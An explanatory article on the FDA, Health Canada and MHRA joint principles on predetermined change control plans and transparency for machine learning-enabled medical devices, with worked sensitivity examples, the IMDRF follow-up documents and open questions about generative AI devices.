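# The FDA, Health Canada and MHRA joint principles on change control plans and transparency for machine learning medical devices

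## What are these two documents, and why did three regulators write them?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published two short sets of principles for machine learning-enabled medical devices (MLMDs), one in October 2023 and the other in June 2024. An MLMD uses a model trained on data to achieve some or all of its medical purpose. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a program that reads an intensive care patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the pattern suggests a problem.

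The first set, released on 24 October 2023, covers changes to a device after a regulator has authorised it. It is roughly 1,000 words long, and the MHRA published it in Britain as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer states in advance which changes it will make to a device, how it will test and deploy them, and what effects they will have. Once a regulator has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. The second set, released on 13 June 2024, is nearly twice as long and, like the first, is not binding. It covers what users, patients and others should know about these devices, and its American edition is the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024).

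The FDA authorises medical devices for the American market, and its Digital Health Center of Excellence led its work on the 2023 principles. Health Canada, the federal health department, regulates devices in Canada and assigned the work to the Digital Health Division of its Medical Devices Directorate. The MHRA oversees medicines and devices in the United Kingdom, and its software and AI team led its part of the work.

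### The problem of changing an authorised device

A regulator authorises one version of a device, based on evidence the manufacturer submits about that version. The manufacturer may then make minor changes and just keep a record of them, but a significant change normally requires another review. In the United States, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission (the application for permission to sell) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it changes the intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients for which the agency authorised the device.

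The arrangement suits a product whose design stays the same for years, but machine learning models rarely stay the same because manufacturers retrain them. Retraining uses new examples to adjust the model's internal numbers, so the same scan can produce a different answer afterwards. In April 2019 the FDA, in *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, predicted that many changes to such software would involve retraining or a new model architecture, and that both would need review before release under its existing guidance. The machine learning software it had authorised by then was typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same output and use did not alter the model. Other software can keep learning after sale, and every adaptation it makes counts as a modification.

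One of the FDA's examples of an update is a mammogram tool that becomes more sensitive to lesions suspicious for cancer. Suppose its manufacturer achieves this by retraining the tool on more images from the same kind of patient. The manufacturer makes no new claims for the device, but its performance has changed significantly, so the better version waits for review while clinics keep using the one that misses more lesions. A company that retrains twice a year could face that wait twice a year. The case for PCCPs began as an argument about how often models change. The FDA did not estimate the delay in 2019, and neither did the three regulators in 2023, who wrote only that regulatory expectations "may not always coincide" with the pace of development.

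Letting manufacturers change models freely would remove the wait but create other risks. The FDA gave the hypothetical example of software that uses skin images to manage scar healing, which is a low-risk use. If the manufacturer retrained it to diagnose melanoma, a wrong answer could leave a cancer untreated, and the regulator would have seen evidence only about scars. The FDA thought it inappropriate for any pre-agreed plan to cover such a change. Smaller changes carry risk too. A model retrained on images from one hospital may improve there but get worse elsewhere, and without a check, nobody might notice until it had harmed someone.

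The regulator reviews a PCCP together with the device, before any of the planned changes are made. The plan includes the tests that each changed version must pass. The manufacturer then carries out the plan without the regulator reviewing each finished update, so the regulator's say is over the method. This is reasonable only if the plan describes the changes precisely enough for a reviewer to judge them in advance.

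### An American proposal

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that manufacturers of machine learning software could submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their first application. It had already accepted modification plans for some genetic sequencing tests. The plan for machine learning software would have two parts. The "pre-specifications" would describe what the manufacturer intended the algorithm to become and define a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The "algorithm change protocol" would set out, step by step, the data and procedures for keeping the changed device safe and effective. The 2023 principles keep both parts and add an assessment of the effects of the changes.

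In the same paper, the FDA sorted changes by whether they affect a device's performance, inputs or intended use. Retraining the mammogram tool changes only its performance. Adapting software to accept scans from another maker's CT machine changes its inputs. Extending a tool from adults to children affects its intended use, and the FDA was then open to plans that covered some changes of this kind, as long as they stayed within the broad terms of the authorisation. The joint wording of 2023 is shorter and looks stricter, because it says that the changes in a plan stay within the original intended use.

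The FDA issued the paper for discussion only and warned that it might need new legislation to carry out the scheme in full. Congress gave the agency express authority for PCCPs in December 2022. By then, the FDA had already authorised cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide its users, in February 2020, and the manufacturer had a PCCP for future modifications, according to the FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021).

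The FDA published that action plan in January 2021 in response to hundreds of comments on its discussion paper. Three of the plan's five parts led to the joint documents. The FDA promised draft guidance on PCCPs, which it hoped to publish in 2021 but published in April 2023, half a year before the joint principles. It also promised to encourage agreement on good machine learning practice, because commenters had complained of many separate efforts to define it, and it planned a public workshop on transparency. The other two parts dealt with methods for finding bias and testing robustness, and with monitoring devices in real use.

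Commenters had repeatedly asked for transparency. They wanted manufacturers to describe the data behind an algorithm, the relevance of its inputs, its logic where possible, the role of its output and the evidence that it worked. The FDA agreed that transparency needed special care for machine learning devices, because they may change over time and their workings can be opaque. It consulted a committee of patients in October 2020 and held the workshop on 14 October 2021 to learn what information manufacturers could usefully put in labelling and public materials. Keith Dreyer, speaking for the American College of Radiology's data science institute, told the workshop that providers need to understand which patient groups the training data represented, as ACR (2021) reported.

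### The ten principles behind both documents

Thirteen days after the workshop, on 27 October 2021, the three regulators published their first joint text. This was a list of ten principles for good machine learning practice (GMLP), available in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). In brief, they ask developers to:

1. draw on expertise from several disciplines throughout the device's life;
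2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
3. use study participants and data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data independent of test data;
5. base reference datasets, against which they judge the model's answers, on the best available methods;
6. fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use;
7. focus on the performance of the human and the AI working together (extended in 2024);
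8. test the device under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear, essential information (extended in 2024);
10. monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining (extended in 2023).

The 2023 principles draw on the whole list, especially its tenth item. There the regulators had asked for "appropriate controls" on models that manufacturers retrain after release, and had named three dangers: overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and fails on new ones; unintended bias; and degradation, for instance when the data a device receives in use drift away from its training data. They had not described what the controls should look like, and a PCCP is one way to provide them.

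The transparency principles build mainly on the seventh and ninth of the earlier principles. The ninth already listed information users should have, including the intended use, performance for relevant subgroups, the characteristics of the training and test data, and known limitations. The seventh gives the reason this information matters. Even a good model can lead to a bad result if a clinician misreads its output, so testing the model in isolation is not enough. Under the ninth principle, users should also be told about modifications and updates, which connects it to change control.

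In 2021 the three agencies said they expected the list to inform the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that publishes common technical documents that members can choose to adopt. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (N88, 27 January 2025) drew on the list and has ten principles in the same order. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called them "practically identical" to the 2021 set.

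That is fair as to the headings, but the forum reworked the text beneath them. The first principle now begins with a clear understanding of the intended use. Under the seventh, developers should consider overreliance by users, the device's level of autonomy and foreseeable misuse. Under the ninth, users should also receive information about benefits, risks and study methods, and about the scope and timing of updates. The introduction has a new passage on generative AI. A generative AI device may be built on a large general-purpose model that its manufacturer did not build, and IMDRF considers its performance harder to demonstrate. The FDA's web page on GMLP now points readers to the forum's version.

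All three countries report that they have implemented N88, as do China, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, according to the implementation report that IMDRF (2026) issued on 1 September. In that report, "implemented" means that a regulator follows all relevant elements, concepts and principles of a document. The members report their own status, and the entry is not evidence of what manufacturers do. Implementation was also easy for the three regulators to claim, because the text was already largely their own. The United Kingdom claims full implementation of only one other document in the report, a terminology for reporting adverse events.

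### What the regulators wanted from the joint texts

The three agencies gave two main objectives for the 2023 principles: to set out the characteristics of a robust PCCP, and to keep manufacturers and others talking to regulators about the concept. Both objectives were meant to support international harmonisation, which the agencies mentioned several times in a very short text. A company may sell one model in all three countries. If one regulator accepts its plan and another wants a new application for every update, the company must either hold the update back everywhere or maintain different versions. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the international text that carried over the five principles, similarly warns that differences in how countries adopt PCCPs may complicate manufacturers' plans.

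The regulators set out to harmonise the core concept of PCCPs. They said that manufacturers might develop and implement the plans differently in different jurisdictions, and they set no common form or procedure. This was probably as much as they could offer in October 2023, when the FDA had a new statute but only draft guidance, and the final guidance was still months away.

Troy Tazbaz, then director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, argued in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2023) that agreement between countries would make regulation more predictable and bring safe improvements to health care providers faster. He also expected it to speed up device innovation in the United States. He presented the work as part of the agency's commitment to health equity, reasoning that companies develop and deploy these devices globally.

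In his announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Tazbaz (2024) gave two objectives for the transparency principles: to foster international harmonisation and to stress that transparency matters throughout a device's life. The harmonising aim hardly appears in the principles themselves, where the regulators offered "considerations" for good practice and hoped that further discussion would help produce consensus standards. They added that transparency is good practice for every medical device, with or without machine learning.

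Both documents end their introductions by inviting comments, either by email to any of the three agencies or through the FDA's public docket FDA-2019-N-1185. The FDA opened this docket for its 2019 discussion paper, which led to both documents and to the earlier GMLP principles. The regulators also used it for comments on the GMLP principles.

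## What do the 2023 principles ask of a change control plan?

The joint definition of a PCCP has three parts: the planned modifications to a device, the protocol for implementing and controlling them, and the assessment of their impacts. Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays. Hospitals have started buying a new make of scanner whose images look slightly different, and the company wants to retrain its model on those images.

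- **Planned modification:** the company will retrain the existing model on adult chest X-rays from the new scanners and change nothing else.
- **Protocol:** the company sets out how it will collect and label the images, which images it will hold back for testing, what score a new version must reach, and how it will install that version or withdraw it.
- **Impact assessment:** the company considers what could go wrong. The retrained model might do better on the new scanners and worse on the old ones, for example, so the company adds a test on images from the old ones.

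The score in the protocol is an acceptance criterion, a performance threshold that the company sets in advance. Here it applies to sensitivity, the share of real collapsed lungs that the software flags. The company promises that the lower 95% confidence bound of sensitivity will stay at or above 87%. The bound allows for chance in which patients were in the test. It is usually calculated as *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the sensitivity measured on *n* cases.

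Suppose the company tests an update on 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If the update finds 364 of them, its sensitivity is 91.0% and the lower bound is about 88.2%, so the company releases it. If it finds only 352, its sensitivity is 88.0%, which is still above 87%, but the lower bound is about 84.8%, so the company stops the update.

### Focused and bounded

Under the first principle, a PCCP describes specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, all within the device's original intended use. In the MHRA's published text, the description "can include" the extent of the changes, their impacts, the methods for testing them, and a way to detect and then stop or reverse a change that fails its criteria. The company only has to test before release to stop an update, but to reverse one it must keep the old version working and be able to restore it in every hospital.

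Retraining the software for new scanners fits this principle because the software is still used to detect the same condition in the same patient group. Extending it to children does not fit, because the regulator authorised it for adults. The company would need a new marketing submission for that change, even if the software performed well on children's X-rays.

The regulators did not say how specific a description of a planned change has to be. "Retraining for scanner model X" is clear enough for a reviewer to judge, but "retraining for any future scanner" might cover machines that nobody has built, and the 2023 text has no rule against it. The regulators also set no limit on the number of changes in one plan.

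### Risk based

Under the second principle, risk management should drive the plan's intent, design and implementation, from the device's inception to its use. The X-ray company would start by considering the harm each kind of error can do. A missed collapsed lung can leave a patient without urgent treatment, while a false alarm mostly wastes a radiologist's time. The company would therefore set its strictest criterion for misses. It would still need to limit false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would have 100% sensitivity.

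Risk management also has to ensure that "individual and cumulative changes" remain appropriate over time. The word "cumulative" matters because small losses add up. Suppose the plan had a different criterion, under which each update may lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity against the version before it. Three updates could then go as follows, with 400 test cases each time:

| Version | Cases found | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Loses no more than one point against previous version? | Lower bound at least 87%? |
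|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 368 | 92.0% | 89.3% | – | Yes |
| Update 1 | 364 | 91.0% | 88.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 360 | 90.0% | 87.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 3 | 356 | 89.0% | 85.9% | Yes | No |

Each update passes the comparison with the version before it, but the software ends up three points worse than the version the regulator reviewed. The fixed floor blocks the third update. Comparing each update with the authorised version would also catch the decline, and would catch it sooner if the company allowed only one point of loss in total. The regulators identified the problem but did not choose a remedy or say how much risk is acceptable.

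### Evidence based

Under the third principle, the manufacturer should have evidence that the device stays safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer should justify its methods and measures scientifically and clinically, in proportion to the risk, and specify how it will show the device's benefits and risks before and after a change.

In practice, this means settling details such as the number of test cases and the formula for the lower bound before seeing any results. An update that found 91 of 100 collapsed lungs would have the same 91.0% sensitivity as the one the company released, but it would fail because its lower bound would be about 85.4%. With 360 of 400 cases found, the usual formula gives a bound of 87.1%, while the Wilson interval, which statisticians often prefer for proportions, gives 86.7%. A company that had not named its formula could pick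 the one that the update would pass.

The company could also train twenty versions and test each on the same 400 X-rays, and one might pass by luck. The regulators set no minimum number of cases, prescribed no performance measure, and did not mention repeated attempts. That is understandable in a short text covering every kind of MLMD, since a sensitivity threshold that suits chest X-rays would not apply to software that calculates insulin doses. But it leaves the quality of the evidence to whoever writes the plan and whoever reviews it.

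### Transparent

Under the fourth principle, best practice is to give users and other stakeholders clear and appropriate information, and to plan to keep them informed, so that they know how the device performs before and after a change. The regulators suggest describing the data used to develop and modify the device, and showing that the data reflect the intended patients. They also list testing, describing the device before and after the change, and detecting and responding to deviations in performance.

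For the X-ray software, the company might send each hospital a notice with the new version number, the release date, the source of the new training images, and the old and new sensitivity for each make of scanner. The notice would also include instructions for radiologists on reporting a suspected fault. The principle does not specify whether hospitals should be told about updates before they arrive or about updates that failed, or who the "other stakeholders" are. The 2024 principles cover audiences and timing in more detail.

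### Total product lifecycle perspective

Under the last principle, manufacturers should keep considering the views of all stakeholders and use the regulatory, quality and risk management measures they already have, including monitoring, reporting and responding to safety concerns. This principle adds the least new material of the five, because the second and third already include risk management and evidence over the device's whole life.

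Under the principles, a PCCP should be part of the company's ordinary procedures. For example, if radiologists complain that the updated software misses collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain, the complaint should reach the people who run the plan, and they should investigate before releasing anything else. If the remedy is among the planned changes, they can make it under the plan. Otherwise, the company must consider whether the remedy needs a new submission. The company also proposes how often to check performance in hospitals and how large a fall should trigger a return to the old version.

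### The international version of 2026

IMDRF's N90 document on predetermined change control plans, finalized in August 2026, cites the 2023 principles and keeps their five headings. It applies to all medical device software, with or without machine learning. Like the 2023 text, it creates no requirements, and IMDRF declined to define which types of change are acceptable. In a footnote, IMDRF gives one example of a change that may be acceptable, updating a model with newer data to expand the subset of an existing patient population, provided the intended use stays the same.

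The 2023 principles call for information to go to "users and other stakeholders", but IMDRF refers only to "intended users" and defines users as people who interact with the software. The radiologist in the example is plainly a user, but the patient on the X-ray table and the hospital manager who bought the software probably are not. However, the information must now be "meaningful" and "timely" as well as clear and appropriate. Unlike the 2023 principles, N90 does not mention reversing a change after release. A plan should include a way to ensure that a failed change is never implemented, and the manufacturer may have to fix problems that appear later.

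Most of the added length covers what belongs in a plan. IMDRF calls the three parts the Description of Changes, the Change Plan and the Impact Assessment. It suggests linking each change to its own test, so that a reviewer can find the evidence for it. The acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", though IMDRF gives no figures either. It goes further than the 2023 text on small performance losses that add up. A changed device should continue to meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised software, and manufacturers may compare each change with a version that has none of the changes. They may also describe the cumulative effect of all the changes "where possible".

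IMDRF also distinguishes global from local changes. A global change gives every hospital the same retrained X-ray model, while a local change gives each hospital a version adapted to its own scanners or patients. Local versions may work better where they are used, but they are harder to test, since a small hospital could need years to collect 400 confirmed cases. The company also has to monitor many different versions, and IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow them. A plan can also state whether the software installs changes automatically or a person has to act first.

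The 2023 regulators wrote only about the advantages of PCCPs. IMDRF gives several pages to the costs:

- Manufacturers need more time and money to prepare a submission with a PCCP, which can delay a product's launch. IMDRF suggests that they could instead add the plan when they first apply to change the device.
- Regulators have more to review, and some must finish within the same statutory deadline whether or not there is a PCCP. IMDRF recommends plans with a limited number of changes.
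- A manufacturer that revises an authorised PCCP will probably need a new authorisation for the revision, although some countries may allow minor edits.
- Both sides must keep track of which changes are in use and whether the evidence still supports the device as a whole.

IMDRF did not estimate these costs, but its advice suggests that companies gain most from a plan when they expect to retrain the same model many times, because they can spread the cost of preparing the plan across those updates. For a single update, a company may do better to file an ordinary application.

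### When another company controls the model

The X-ray company owns its model and decides when to retrain it. The maker of a generative AI device often uses a large language model that another company owns and runs, and adds only its own instructions, reference documents and safety filters. That company can change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

The first principle covers specific changes that "a manufacturer intends to implement", so it is hard to apply when another company owns the model a device uses. A PCCP can still work if the device maker's contract lets it stay on one version of the model. The planned change is then the move to the next version, which the device maker tests first. If that version fails, the device maker stays on the old one, at least until the model's owner withdraws it. If the owner alters the model without notice, patients use the new version before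 the device maker has tested it, and there may be no old version to go back to. A PCCP cannot set limits on such a change, because the device maker neither chose it nor knew about it. IMDRF did not address this problem in N90.

The intended use is also harder to keep fixed. After a change to its model, a chatbot authorised to give general information might begin telling patients what to do, even though the manufacturer had not changed the labelling. A plan for such a device would need to include tests of accuracy and of whether the device stays within its intended use.

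The FDA took up these questions on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its web page for the paper, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, does not propose a policy change, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA identifies three sources of change: updates or retraining by the manufacturer, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the developer of an underlying model. The controls it is considering range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. A PCCP is one possible mechanism for changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

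Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper also proposes evaluating the finished device rather than the underlying model alone, and that the agency might have the manufacturer repeat the original tests after a modification. Those tests could check whether the device stays within its role during long conversations. The FDA also suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would give the agency technical information, including commitments to announce updates. Such a file could give device makers the notice they need. But the FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make the file useful.

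Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance and so has a commercial interest, advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud provider. Nightly testing would shorten the time an untested model was in use, but it would detect the change only after it had taken effect.

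Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, pointed out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that American quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes a design, whereas a generative device may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. She thought that PCCPs "could help" but that the quality rules might also need updating. She also criticised the FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose outputs vary. The same criticism applies to PCCPs. The X-ray company can count the collapsed lungs its software found, but a company whose chatbot can give many acceptable answers must first define a correct answer.

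The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomed the idea because it would cost companies less and give the agency more information. Lenz was doubtful because, in her experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do this even where its own guidance allows it.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to test specific clinical tasks rather than general "competency", and to make controls after release proportionate to a device's risk. Task-specific tests would suit PCCPs because a reviewer can approve a threshold in advance only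 if it is clear what the threshold measures.

Few devices, if any, face the problem yet. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises. With that design, a new model could change the wording of a conversation but not the rules behind the treatment.

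British and American officials have so far discussed the subject in broad terms. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, called for a "more proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" and close collaboration with the FDA in a release of 19 October, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, hoped the American process would produce a potential model for other regulators, according to the FDA (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal American policy on generative AI could be months or years away. Until then, regulators may answer questions about third-party models in decisions about individual devices, which is how the first PCCPs appeared.

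## What do the 2024 principles ask manufacturers to disclose, to whom and when?

Under the fourth of the 2023 principles, a manufacturer tells users how a device performs before and after a change. The 2024 principles cover what else people may need to know about an MLMD, starting with the decision to buy it. In the FDA's edition, the three regulators explain four terms:

- **Transparency** is the degree to which appropriate information about a device clearly reaches the relevant audiences. The information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic.
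- **Logic** is information about how the device reached an output, or about the basis for a decision or action.
- **Explainability** is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.
- **Human-centred design** is a way of developing a device in repeated rounds, involving the relevant people throughout and considering their whole experience of using it.

Transparency covers several kinds of information, including the software's logic, and explainability is how well people can follow that logic. The X-ray software could be very transparent but hardly explainable if the company published full test results for a neural network whose workings nobody can put into words. Human-centred design is a method for achieving transparency. For example, the company might draft a warning, check whether radiologists notice and understand it, and then redraft it.

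Much of this came from FDA staff. In January 2024, Shick, Webber and colleagues proposed a definition of transparency in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, they based it on workshop discussions with stakeholders. They also observed that few AI products came with information about the algorithm that consumers could understand.

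### Who and why

The regulators name three audiences: people who use the device, people who receive care with it, and others who make decisions about it, such as administrators, insurers and governing bodies. A patient can belong to either of the first two groups.

According to the 2024 principles, disclosure helps users weigh a device's benefits and risks, notice errors or falling performance, and spot bias. A clear statement of intended use also shows whether the device informs a clinician's judgment or replaces it. For example, a radiologist who wrongly believed that X-ray software had ruled out a collapsed lung might look less carefully for one.

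The regulators also hope that transparency will build trust and encourage adoption. This hope conflicts slightly with the other reasons, because frank disclosure of a device's weaknesses should lead some hospitals not to buy it.

### What

The regulators left the choice of content to the manufacturer, because it depends on the device's benefits and risks and on its users' needs. They call most items "good practice", the logic "valuable" and some others "helpful", without saying whether they meant a ranking. Apart from the logic, the main items are:

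- **Intended use**, including the conditions and settings the device is meant for.
- **Place in the clinical workflow:** what goes in, what comes out, and how the output should affect a clinician's decision. The software might move flagged X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list, while the radiologist still reads the rest.
- **Performance, benefits and risks.**
- **Development:** the machine learning approach, the training and test data, and summaries of clinical studies.
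- **Limitations:** known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, patients who are poorly represented in the data, and situations where the input will differ from the data behind the device.
- **Upkeep:** how a hospital can test the device locally, how the manufacturer will monitor and change it, and how it will report successes and failures.

Performance figures can mislead without a description of the test data. Suppose the X-ray software detects 91% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 5% of X-rays without one. If the company tested it on 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without, it raised 364 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 82% of its alarms were right. In a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same software would raise 91 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 X-rays, so only about 16% of its alarms would be right.

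Confidence intervals matter most for under-represented patients. Suppose 20 of the 400 patients with a collapsed lung also had emphysema, and the software found 18 of them. Its sensitivity for them would be 90%, close to the overall figure, but the usual formula gives a lower bound of about 77%, so the company could not yet tell whether the software works as well for these patients. The regulators refer to confidence intervals "associated with the provided outputs", which could mean this kind of interval or a measure of how certain the result is for one person's X-ray.

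A hospital could test the software on its own past X-rays before relying on it, to find out how well it works with that hospital's scanners and patients.

### Where, when and how

Manufacturers can put information anywhere in the user interface, which the regulators define as everything the user sees, hears or touches, including training, packaging, labelling and alarms. The regulators encourage manufacturers to use the software to adapt information to the user.

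The regulators suggest that manufacturers provide detailed information when someone is deciding whether to acquire a device, and notices when they update the device or learn something new about it. Warnings can also appear at a risky step or in response to a particular input. For example, the X-ray software could warn users when an image comes from a make of scanner that the company never tested it on.

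The regulators again recommend human-centred design, this time for deciding how to disclose the information. The manufacturer should choose the right level of detail for each audience and put the content in a useful order. It can use plain language for some readers and technical language for specialists.

For the X-ray software, the company might divide the information like this:

| Audience | Before use | During use | After an update |
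|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyer | Results by scanner and patient group, likely number of false alarms, instructions for a local test | Monitoring results and newly discovered faults | Old and new results, and whether to repeat the local test |
| Radiologist | What a flag means, and which patients the software handles poorly | A warning about untested scanners or unsuitable images | A short note on anything that affects daily reading |
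| Patient | A plain statement that software helps to sort X-rays and a radiologist reads them | Where to ask questions | Normally nothing, unless a fault may have affected the patient's own result |

An update notice should include bad news, such as lower sensitivity on the old scanners. The patient's row is the hardest to fill, because patients never see the software's screen and probably have no contact with the company. The regulators list patients as an audience but do not say whether the manufacturer or the hospital should inform them.

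### The FDA's draft labelling list and model card

In January 2025 the FDA turned these ideas into detailed recommendations for companies that want to sell AI devices in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance and would not bind companies even once final. Its list of labelling content has 14 headings and is much more specific than the joint text. A company would describe the training data's sources, study sites, sample size and demographic make-up, and how experts established the correct answers. It would give a confidence interval for every performance estimate and generally report results by patient characteristics, site and equipment.

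If a company relies on information to control a risk and tests its usability, the draft also calls for the test to show that users can find the information and apply it. The FDA warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. For example, a label stating that the X-ray software misses more collapsed lungs in women would not make the software safe for them.

The FDA suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short structured summary of a device. Its sample card lists the version, intended use, performance, limitations, risks, maintenance and development data. The agency filled one in for fictitious software that screens heart traces for "Disease X". The completed card gives a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in a study of 25,000 patients from five health systems. An accompanying passage explains that, among 1,000 patients of whom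 200 have the disease, the software would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136. The card also lists the share of participants under 40, which was only 10%, and describes a one-month trial at each hospital and an automatic performance check every six months.

The example also shows, presumably by accident, how a summary can make a device look better than it is. A table comparing the software with an older product gives a sensitivity of 87% for the software and 82% for the older product. The 87% matches the result on data from the development stage, but the independent study found 84%. Someone who read only the table would see an advantage of five percentage points instead of two.

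McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two trade associations complained the FDA's draft guidance partly repeated existing guidance. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026.

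### Should manufacturers have to explain the output?

The regulators consider it valuable to disclose a model's logic "when this information is available and easily understood". Their definition of transparency and their closing summary include only the condition that it be available. Both conditions are imprecise. A company that chooses an opaque model can say that no logic is available, even if it could have built a more readable one, and an explanation that a radiologist easily understands may mean nothing to a patient.

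Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She objected that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot fully match the model's reasoning and may mislead. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. On her view, the condition that logic be "available" is too lenient on manufacturers, because their own design choices partly determine whether it is.

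The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should put evidence of accuracy and reliability ahead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, relying on evidence that it did. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also recommended thorough validation rather than explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not what the model found there, and clinicians may fill the gap with their own assumptions. The FDA's draft also warns that poorly designed explanations could "significantly mislead users", and the agency wants companies to test them.

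Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A model might learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well on treated patients but miss untreated ones, who need help most. A heat map centred on the drain could reveal this mistake. Separate results for patients without a drain would also reveal it, and would show how many cases the model misses. But a heat map can also alert someone to a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

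Performance evidence shows how often a device is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The radiologist can check the X-ray, so good subgroup results are probably more useful than an explanation. A doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an opaque model may have nothing comparable to check. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Medicine* says accuracy may come first in high-risk situations, while other predictions may need an explanation that stakeholders can follow. The joint text leaves the manufacturer to judge which matters more for its device.

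### Trade secrets and information overload

Companies have reason to keep some details private, since a full account of their data and methods could help a competitor. The 2024 principles do not mention trade secrets. In its draft, the FDA tells companies to leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public summaries, but it still wants the summaries to include the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, and the patients' demographics. Most of what a hospital needs is of this kind. For example, a competitor could not rebuild the X-ray software from its sensitivity in patients with emphysema.

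*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that a lack of shared code and data makes it harder for outside groups to reproduce published results. Giving regulators confidential access would only partly solve this problem, because independent researchers would still be unable to check the work.

People may also not read so much information. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that extra detail may detract from understanding. It proposes arranging information in layers, for instance in a digital model card with sections that users open when they need them. This seems sensible for a radiologist, who needs to see a warning about an untested scanner immediately but may never need the list of study sites.

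The FDA also reports that appropriate information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards can increase trust and understanding. But greater willingness is a doubtful measure of success, because good information about a bad device should make people less willing to use it.

### What companies publish

The FDA publishes summaries for most of the devices it authorises, and researchers have used them to measure disclosure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Many summaries lacked the study design, the patients' demographics or any assessment of bias. Only 6.1% of the devices had reports of safety risks, and 39.4% had results in a peer-reviewed publication.

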